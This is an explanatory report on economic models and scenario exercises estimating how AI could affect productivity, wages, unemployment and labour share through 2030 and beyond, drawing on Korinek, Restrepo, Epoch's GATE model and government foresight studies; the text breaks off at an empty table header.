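The labour share is there because AI cuts the cost of work that people used to do, and labour makes up 60 percent of all costs. The rule follows from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten: in an efficient economy, a small cost saving on one activity raises total productivity in proportion to what the economy spends on that activity. For the three scenarios it gives

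- modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.007
- substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.032
- extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144.

The full model gives gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The rule is least accurate in the extreme case because Hulten's theorem applies to small changes.

The gain in the extreme scenario is twenty times the gain in the modest one because three differences multiply. AI's reach grows by a factor of 2.5, its use by a factor of 3, and the gain per task by a factor of about 2.7.

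Adoption matters as much as AI's reach. In the extreme scenario, the gain would fall from 0.144 to 0.048 if adoption stayed at 20 percent, and to 0.058 if reach stayed at 20 percent instead. Better AI probably raises the gain per task too, so technology affects at least two of the three factors. Even so, if AI becomes extremely capable but adoption is slow, the productivity gain should be much closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one.

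The rule leaves out the share of AI use that automates tasks, because a task that costs 36 percent less saves the economy the same amount whether a lawyer does it faster or software does it alone. But that share strongly affects who receives the savings.

### The results for 2030

Most of the figures below compare each scenario with the no-AI path, on which GDP grows 2 percent a year.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
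|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
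| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI handles only 30 percent of all work, or about half of cognitive work, and people do the rest.

GDP rises by more than productivity because the economy also adds capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds 5 to 6 percent to output. Productivity adds about 3 percent and higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent, for a total of roughly the 8.3 percent in the table.

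A similar multiplication gives the fall in labour's share of income:

fall = labour share × share of all tasks done with AI × share automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task).

In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.16, or 16 points, compared with 14.8 points in the full model. A fall of four points in under four years would nearly match the decline in the American labour share over the four decades after 1980. The starting value of 60 percent is a convention, and other measures are lower. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

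This second formula does not include the gain per task, so AI that is barely cheaper than people moves as much income to capital as AI that is far cheaper, as long as both automate the same work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the barely cheaper kind "so-so" automation. It is the worst kind for workers, because they lose the income without the economy getting much richer.

In the substantial scenario, cognitive wages are 0.3 percent below a path on which wages rise about 1.7 percent a year. A cognitive worker who kept her job would therefore still earn roughly 5 percent more in 2030 than in mid-2026, after inflation, although *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes these wages as stalling. Cognitive wages end up lower than they were in 2026 only in the extreme scenario.

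In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises 9.7 percent, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI. The average rises because it covers only people with jobs, and about 8 percent fewer people have one.

### Why cognitive wages fall while others rise

Most economic activity needs cognitive and manual work together. Anthropic's example is construction. If AI makes designs and permits quicker to produce, developers start more projects and need more builders, whom AI can't replace in this model. Demand for other workers therefore follows

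change in other employment = change in GDP − σ × change in other wages,

with all changes in logs. The elasticity σ measures how easily buyers switch between tasks when prices change. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that tasks mostly complement one another.

In the extreme scenario, the other occupations would employ nearly 40 percent more workers if people could change jobs instantly. By 2030 they have gained only about 13 percent, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. With GDP up by 0.28 in logs and employment in these occupations up by 0.13, the formula puts their wages up by (0.28 − 0.13)/0.5 = 0.30, or about 35 percent, compared with 33.6 percent in the full model. Their wages rise because these workers are scarce, not because AI has made them more productive.

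In cognitive work, by contrast, more people want jobs than employers will hire at the going wage. The wage falls toward the level at which everyone would find work, but it closes only half the gap each year, and employers lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). In the long run, once everyone who needs to move has done so, both groups in the model earn the same wage, which is typically higher than it would be without AI.

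Some of the economists who read the draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Their objection depends largely on the value of σ. Suppose AI augments lawyers and makes contract review 36 percent cheaper. With σ at 0.5, clients order 25 percent more reviews, but each takes less time, so lawyers spend 20 percent fewer hours on them. With σ at 1.5, clients order nearly twice as many reviews and lawyers work 25 percent more hours. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, but they don't report scenario results for σ above 1.

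A high σ would help workers less where AI automates the review, because the software would handle the extra orders. The objection is therefore stronger in the modest scenario, where half of AI use augments workers, than in the extreme one.

### Capital supply and sticky wages

The results depend a good deal on the elasticity of capital supply, which has little to do with AI. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, meaning that investors supply 3 percent more capital when the rent on capital rises by 1 percent.

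If they supplied only 1 percent more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would be 9.2 percent below it. With unlimited capital at a constant return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher. The same change moves the average wage in the substantial scenario from 1.6 percent below the no-AI path to 5.6 percent above it. More capital raises wages, even though it includes the machines that replace people, because the scenario fixes how much work AI does. When computers are scarce, their owners charge high rents and keep most of the gain, so a larger supply lowers rents and lets more of the gain reach workers.

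A value of 3 is half what one study of long-run saving suggests, but it implies more capital than American households and firms would supply in five years at historical rates of saving. Korinek and colleagues justify it by noting that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that building it takes only a year or two. Electricity may be harder to add that quickly. If power shortages delay data centres, a lower value would be more realistic, and wages would do worse.

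The other number is how fast cognitive wages adjust. The next table shows the extreme scenario with different shares of the wage gap remaining after a year. The standard case is one half.

| Share of wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Other wages | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| One half | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
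| Three-quarters | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| Nine-tenths | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Unemployment in the extreme scenario can thus range from 3 to 15 percent with the same AI. Cognitive workers are worse off in every row, through either lower wages or lost jobs. GDP varies much less, from 29 to 37 percent above the no-AI path.

The evidence on wage adjustment is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests a value near nine-tenths. But new hires' pay follows productivity closely, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, which suggests a much lower value. Korinek and colleagues chose one half because firms cut pay in large crises, as many did in 2009 and 2020.

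### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In the extreme scenario, labour gets 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI. Workers as a group therefore receive almost exactly what they would have received from a share of about 60 percent of the smaller economy (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Income from capital rises by 81 percent.

The cognitive occupations' total pay falls by 31 percent. Without AI, that pay would have been 0.62 × 0.6 = 37 percent of GDP, so the loss is about 12 percent of no-AI GDP, or 9 percent of the larger GDP in the scenario. Restoring the group's income would take a transfer of that size, which is about as much as the United States spends on Social Security (pensions) and Medicare (health care for older people) combined.

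According to the paper, the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead after paying for this. But its results seem to imply a gain of around 50 percent, because the rise in GDP is already net of what cognitive workers lose.

Growth this fast would also raise tax revenue. Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR that it would give governments options "unimaginable today". But governments have never made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. Korinek and colleagues mention the American regions that lost industry to Chinese imports, where most of those who lost out never received compensation.

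Compensating workers can be harder to pay for when AI is less powerful. One variant keeps the substantial scenario's assumptions about AI's reach, use and gain per task, but assumes that 90 percent of AI use automates work, no new tasks appear, changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than on the no-AI path, but total labour income is lower. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, compared with roughly a third in the extreme scenario.

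### What the American public expects

For comparison, Korinek and colleagues commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Morning Consult asked them when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-worthy discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI for the tasks it can do, whether AI would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

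The median respondent expected that AI would manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, that people would use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and that about half of that use would be automation. Running each person's answers through the model gives a median result of GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, which is close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's web page gives slightly higher figures of 10 percent for GDP and about 5 percent for unemployment.

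The model produced these figures from the responses of the 3,259 people who gave usable answers to all five questions about 2030. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves. The survey did not ask about some of the model's assumptions, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital, so Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for them. This choice probably pulled the results toward that scenario.

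Turning the list of tasks into a share of the economy was harder still. Six of the eight tasks translated to 71 percent of cognitive work, but when cognitive workers estimated how much of their own working time AI could handle by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent. By that estimate, AI could handle 17 percent of all work rather than 44 percent, which is below even the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the productivity rule would give 0.018 instead of 0.046. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know about parts of their jobs that the eight tasks leave out.

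About 30 percent of respondents thought AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it at least halves the time. The middle half of the GDP results ranges from 3 to 19 percent. About a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario, which is closer to the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* cites his earlier estimate that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent.

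### How other estimates compare

Several well-known estimates of AI's effect on productivity fall within this range. The modest scenario's 1.6 percent is slightly above Acemoglu's 2025 estimate and of the same order as the OECD estimate by Filippucci, Gal and Schief. Korinek and colleagues match the substantial scenario with 2023 forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's, in which AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or nearly 8 percent over five years. They also put the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 projection in this group but don't quote its figure, so that comparison is the least certain.

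*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, and assume slow adoption and limited demand. Under the productivity rule, such models have a smaller reach than later ones and probably a smaller gain per task, while slow adoption means less use. This partly explains why the estimates are low. The highest estimates assume general AI that improves itself. The paper describes the low estimates as a few percent over a decade, whereas the modest scenario reaches its 1.6 percent by the start of 2030.

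Acemoglu's method uses the same kind of calculation as the productivity rule, so a sceptic and an optimist can compare their assumptions one at a time. Comparing only their totals can mislead, because different assumptions can give the same total. An analyst who thinks that AI can affect 40 percent of work, but that people will use it for only a tenth of that, gets 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.007. The modest case reaches the same result with half the capability and twice the adoption. The two forecasts would diverge as soon as adoption sped up.

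The gain per task may be the least certain factor. Korinek and colleagues start from log gains of 0.30 to 0.45, based on workplace trials and leading firms. Tamkin and McCrory estimated 1.6 from conversations with Claude, which means people work about five times as fast with AI. Such estimates may miss time people spend on a task outside the conversation. If 1.6 were right for 2030, the rule would give 0.115 for the substantial scenario, not far below the figure for the extreme scenario.

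Peter McCrory, who also co-wrote the model, has published estimates of annual growth based on how people use Claude. 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a Chinese report on a discussion at Harvard in September 2026, gives his figure as 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year from current models and patterns of use. The estimate assumes that the gains spread through the whole economy over a decade. The economist Jason Furman replied that the unautomated parts of the economy could limit the total. The September model includes this effect through its low σ, which shifts spending toward work that AI has not made cheaper.

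Ben Moll and Alex Imas, both economists, reject predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade altogether. Nolan reports their calculation that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year, and would make the world a hundred times richer in 30. Moll lists five conditions for such growth:

- Automation spreads far faster than it ever has.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
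- There is enough demand to absorb the extra output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI improves itself through automated research.

The extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent only in its final year, and the model ends there, so it doesn't contradict Moll and Imas about the longer run. But it assumes the first condition is met, since AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent in three and a half years. Some economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects that were already visible.

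### What the model leaves out

The model works out GDP from what the economy can produce and assumes that someone buys it. In a real economy with 12 percent unemployment, people without wages would spend less, and the firms that sell to them would lay off more workers. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce this kind of slump. It also leaves out financial crises, which could follow if investors had borrowed heavily to build data centres that weren't profitable. Both omissions mean that unemployment could be higher and GDP lower than in the table. However, the model also ignores the demand that building data centres adds.

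The model also omits catastrophic risks from AI and government responses, which could soften the losses or slow adoption. It does not follow individual workers either. In the model, a former manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, with no penalty for lost experience, so it understates how much displaced workers lose.

The model includes the idea-production equation but applies it to research in the whole economy. Returns to research in the model are about 0.35, far below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. In the extreme scenario, extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. New ideas in the model also do not make AI better at automating work. According to Anthropic's page, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but this improvement enters the model as an assumption about the gain per task,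 not as a result. More than one of the economists consulted thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The scenarios' most important omission for individual workers may be robotics. In every scenario, people who lose cognitive jobs move into other occupations, where wages rise because no machines compete for the work. Capable robots would add to output but also compete for those jobs, leaving displaced cognitive workers with fewer places to go.

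## What happens to wages and growth if AI can do every task

Some economists have gone beyond the 2030 model and asked what would happen if displaced workers had no other work to move into. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define general AI strictly, as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, wages can rise forever or fall by more than half within a few years, depending on how complex human work is and how fast machines take it over.

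### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh split work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling a theory, planning a lecture and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over rough ground ranks much higher, although people find it easy. As computing improves, automation moves up the ranking. New occupations don't add tasks at the top, because they only recombine the same small tasks. This is a harsher assumption than in the 2030 model, where automation can create new work for people.

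Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Capital is measured so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 in the simulations, as in the 2030 model. As long as labour is scarcer than capital, output and the wage are

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

w = (1/A) · (Y/L)² · (1 − Φ)²,

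where A is the general level of technology. With A and L both set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Share of tasks automated | Output, 10 units of capital | Wage, 10 units of capital | Wage, 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

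In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first because machines take over the simple tasks and people can concentrate on the ones that were holding back production. With 10 units of capital, wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, then fall as too many workers crowd into too few tasks. At 91 percent, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The fall can be more sudden if tasks are stronger complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages are still rising when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 percent.

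With 100 units of capital, the wage is still rising at 90 percent automation. Wages therefore depend on whether investment, which makes people's remaining work more valuable, keeps up with automation, which pushes them into fewer tasks. But at 100 percent automation the wage falls, however much capital there is.

### How the race can end

In the first scenario, human work has no upper limit of complexity, and machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year without ever automating them all. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, capital can grow by up to 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. Faster automation helps workers until it reaches 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that, capital can't keep up,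 and when automation reaches 15 percent a year, wages grow by only 6 percent. If automation exceeds 18 percent a year, wages fall to what capital earns and stay there, even though some tasks always remain for people.

But the human brain is finite, so there may be a limit to how complex a task people can do. If so, machines eventually reach that limit, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

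A collapse in wages would not prove that AI could do every task. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks unautomated. Wages collapse but recover from around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

The 18 percent growth rate comes from the formula (A − 0.04 − 0.10)/2. Here 0.04 reflects people's impatience, 0.10 is the yearly wear on machines, and 2 measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. A is set at 0.5, meaning that a unit of capital produces half its own value each year without human help. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent. Nobody has observed an economy without human labour, so there is little evidence for either value of A.

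### What the date changes

Korinek built his three scenarios for policymakers on this model. The table combines them with the simulations in the 2024 paper. The pace of automation and the final wage follow from that paper's published parameters.

| | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex human task | No upper limit | Automated in year 20 | Automated in year 5 |
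| Pace of automation | 1% of remaining tasks a year | 2% of all tasks a year | 8% of all tasks a year |
| Output growth | About 2% a year | Rises to 18% a year | Rises to 18% a year, sooner |
| Path of wages | Rise roughly with output | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Final wage | Keeps rising | 64% below the start | 64% below the start |

Both AGI scenarios start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and end with machines able to do every task. If the capital stock stayed at its initial level, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. The fast scenario reaches 82 percent in under three years and the slow one in about eleven. Investment delays the point at which labour stops being scarce, and the slow scenario leaves far more time to invest.

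A later date therefore gives workers more years of reasonable wages but does not change what happens afterward. Someone who was 45 when Korinek published the scenarios in December 2023 would be 65 at the end of the slow scenario and could have saved for retirement, but would be only 50 at the end of the fast one. Governments would have enough time to build a new tax or pension system in two decades, but five years may be too short.

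By October 2024, Korinek had moved the fast scenario to "within 3-5 years", or 2027 to 2029, according to his slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024). He still gave each of the three scenarios more than a 10 percent chance.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, considers the long run, after the transition. He assumes that some finite amount of computation, with robots where necessary, can replace any kind of human work, and that the supply of computation grows without limit.

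He then divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, possibly including crafts, hospitality and customer support, can stay as it is while everything else grows. In the long run, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

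If the computation needed to replace an hour of a translator's work costs $25, no employer would pay a translator more than $25 an hour. But the wage doesn't fall to zero, because employing the translator frees computing power for something else. If translation is supplementary and AI never takes it over, the wage is below $25, since a higher wage would make automation worthwhile. Although computing has become cheaper for decades, this ceiling eventually stops falling in Restrepo's model, because each extra unit of computing power adds the same amount to output.

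With wages capped and the economy still growing, labour's share of income approaches zero, though this could take years. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If replacing a worker takes as much computation as a brain performs, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take at least 36,000 times the world's computing capacity. If that capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips recently has, it would be sufficient in roughly 9 to 13 years. Efficient algorithms could shorten that considerably, since a machine need not work the way a brain does.

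Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so total wages can't fall below the earlier level. This is compatible with the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe because the two results use different starting points. In the table with 10 units of capital, the wage is 1.0 when machines do nothing and 1.0 again when they can do everything. Restrepo compares those two ends, because his earlier economy uses only human labour. Korinek and Suh start partway up the curve, where workers already benefit from a lot of capital. Real workers also benefit from capital, so their wages could fall from today's level without breaking Restrepo's guarantee. As he acknowledges, the guarantee also fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources.

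The transition to that long run can be gradual or uneven. If computing power is the limit, firms automate each task gradually as they can afford the computing power, and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit and computing power is plentiful, firms can automate a whole task as soon as someone finds a method. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way lose their scarcity premium at once, while others keep large premiums for a time.

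### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive when it exceeds 30 percent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in under three years. The argument that AI could cause such growth starts from the limited supply of labour. A company can build more factories but not more people to run them, so each additional factory adds less output than the last. If AI can do the work, companies can invest in labour as well as factories. They can then reinvest what they produce in more of both, and growth no longer slows as capital accumulates.

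*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, quantifies this. As in Davidson's compute-centric framework, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for further investment in AI. In GATE, each tenfold increase in the effective compute used to train the best AI automates the same additional share of tasks. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise consumption over time, and by default this planner knows exactly how automation will proceed.

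Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and above 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. They then add three assumptions that slow growth: investors are unsure how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never find other work. Growth is still 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak.

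Some of these numbers are clearly wrong as forecasts. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because the potential gain is most of the $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. That investment is more than 30 times what the four biggest American spenders planned for 2026. Accounting for uncertainty and for research benefits that investors can't capture lowers the figure only to about 15 percent of output, and Potlogea and Ho don't know what explains the rest of the gap. Investors may be too cautious, or they may see obstacles that the model leaves out. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts and trusts the general pattern more than the numbers.

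GATE does not produce wages at all, and it leaves out some things that would make growth faster, such as AI's contribution to science outside computing. Korinek and Suh examine that contribution separately, using the idea-production equation. Let Γ be the automated share of research, Φ the automated share of production and φ the effect of past ideas on new ones. Output heads toward infinity in finite time if

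Γ > (1 − Φ) · (1 − φ).

If 1 − φ is 2 and machines do half of all research, this explosion happens once machines do more than three-quarters of production. Wages then rise too, because better technology increases the output of even easily replaced workers. Restrepo finds no such explosion. In his model, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If computing power grows by 10 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 15 percent. The results differ because Restrepo fixes the growth of computing power in advance, whereas Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build more machines. Their condition also assumes that tasks substitute for one another more easily than in their main model, which makes an explosion easier to reach.

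### Weak links

The most common objection to explosive growth is that human bottlenecks like those in software development would hold back the whole economy. In GATE, the parameter ρ sets how much each task holds back the others, with more negative values meaning tighter bottlenecks. The table below shows how far output could rise if AI labour were unlimited in the automated tasks, workers moved freely into the remaining tasks, and other capital stayed fixed. The values follow from GATE's default settings and from the tightest bottlenecks it allows.

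| Share of tasks automated | Default bottlenecks (ρ = −0.65) | Tightest bottlenecks (ρ = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 6 times |

These are total gains, so the growth rate depends on how long automation takes. If AI automates 30 percent of tasks in five years, the default case adds about 12 percent a year, but spread over twenty years, the same gain adds 3 percent a year.

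The default value of ρ comes from studies of past substitution across whole economies. The study of software developers by Demirer and colleagues implies a ρ of −3 between AI's output and human effort, which is closer to the tight case. Potlogea and Ho reply that even much tighter bottlenecks rarely prevent rapid growth in their simulations. If AI can do every task, human work is no longer a bottleneck, so the objection is strongest against scenarios in which AI does nearly everything but people still have to do something essential.

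### Scarce land, energy and minerals

Physical resources can remain a bottleneck even when AI does all the work. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that a resource in fixed supply accounts for 10 percent of income. Doubling machines and workers then multiplies output by only 1.87, and each further round of investment earns less until growth stops. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

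That version is too pessimistic because it leaves out other technological progress, such as farmers learning to grow far more on the same land. Chips are scarce now, but people can build more chip factories, so energy and raw materials are more likely to be the lasting limits. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy too. GATE gives fixed resources no weight by default, so its headline growth rates don't reflect any limit those resources might place on output. Users can raise their share to 30 percent, at which point doubling everything else multiplies output by only 1.62.

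GATE limits how efficient chips can become but omits some other technical barriers. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Epoch's estimate of the largest feasible run in 2030 falls within that range.

### Work that people want people to do

Humans may keep some jobs because customers or voters prefer it. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and show that enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages rising after full automation becomes possible. If people always spent 5 percent of their income on human services, total wages would grow as fast as the economy. Once the economy was 20 times larger, wages from those services alone would equal today's entire GDP.

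Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist when a tireless system with far more knowledge was available, or deny sick children better treatment because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh raise a similar doubt about judges, whose errors might become hard to defend if AI were demonstrably fairer. These examples concern quality, but people also pay for human effort where a machine already does better. For example, audiences still watch chess grandmasters play, although engines can beat them all.

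Laws could reserve work for people regardless of what customers want. GATE includes no such laws. Korinek and Suh calculate what a government would do if it cared only about wages and faced AGI in 20 years. It would allow automation at full speed for about 14 years and then slow it down, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The country would give up little output at first but eventually almost all the output it could have had, and the government would have to keep the rule in force as that loss grew.

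### Who owns the machines

Falling wages make people poor only if wages are their main income. In the models of Korinek and Suh and in GATE, one representative household owns all the capital, so it becomes richer in the AGI scenarios even as wages collapse. In reality, capital ownership is very unequal. Suppose output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 5 percent. Total wages then fall from 0.6 to 0.5 of the original GDP, and households that own no capital become about 17 percent poorer.

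Wages may also diverge among workers. In a version of their model where workers differ in skill, Korinek and Suh find that wages keep rising for a shrinking group who can still do what machines can't, while everyone else earns only what capital does. Skills lose their value once machines acquire them, so the people who invested the most in education can lose the most.

In the tenfold example, a 10 percent tax on capital income would raise 95 percent of the original GDP, more than all wages before AGI. Korinek suggests starting with a small basic income that governments could increase if necessary. Restrepo also mentions a universal income, as well as treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Either policy would be harder for a country whose citizens own little computing power, because most of the income would go to owners abroad.

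The effect of such a tax on wages depends on its timing. While some tasks still require people, anything that discourages investment also holds down wages, because wages keep up with automation only if enough capital accumulates. Once machines can do every task, wages in the model no longer depend on the amount of capital, so a tax that slowed investment would reduce growth but not wages.

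## Society, politics and security in the scenario exercises

Economists can calculate how much a tax on AI's owners would raise, but they have no agreed equations for predicting whether voters would demand it or whether a foreign AI company could block it. Foresight teams, which help governments and companies plan for uncertain futures, explore such questions by writing several contrasting stories about the same period.

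### From uncertainties to stories

A foresight team starts by listing critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that nobody can predict. It gives each factor two or more possible outcomes, combines them, and discards the combinations that don't make sense. It then writes a narrative for each remaining combination, or for a few of them, and planners check how their policies would fare in each narrative.

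The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has the simplest design. It combines the pace of AI progress (exponential or incremental) with workers' readiness for AI (widespread or limited) to give four scenarios for 2030. Exponential progress leads to Supercharged Progress if readiness is widespread and to the Age of Displacement if it is limited. Incremental progress leads to the Co-Pilot Economy if readiness is widespread and to Stalled Progress if it is limited.

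Adding factors soon makes the number of combinations unmanageable. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, underlie this grid and allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with help from 20 outside experts. It published five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings.

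The team made some of these cuts for editorial reasons. For example, it left out a future in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

The Threshold 2030 conference instead started from assumed levels of AI capability. In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston and received three descriptions of AI in 2030: improved versions of existing chatbots, systems that beat people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks, and systems that beat people at all mental work. The participants then described how each would affect the economy and society.

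### The five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science rates each of its 2026 scenarios from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties. (Some of its charts differ slightly from the scores below, which come from the narratives.)

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
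| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Whether a high score is desirable depends on the scale. A 5 for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers, while a 5 for security means that AI systems do what people intend and cause less harm. The ends of each scale are plausible extremes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means that AI is substantially better than in 2026.

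The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does, which is close to the usual definition of general AI. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

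| Scenario | Jobs | Public services | Security | Relations between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
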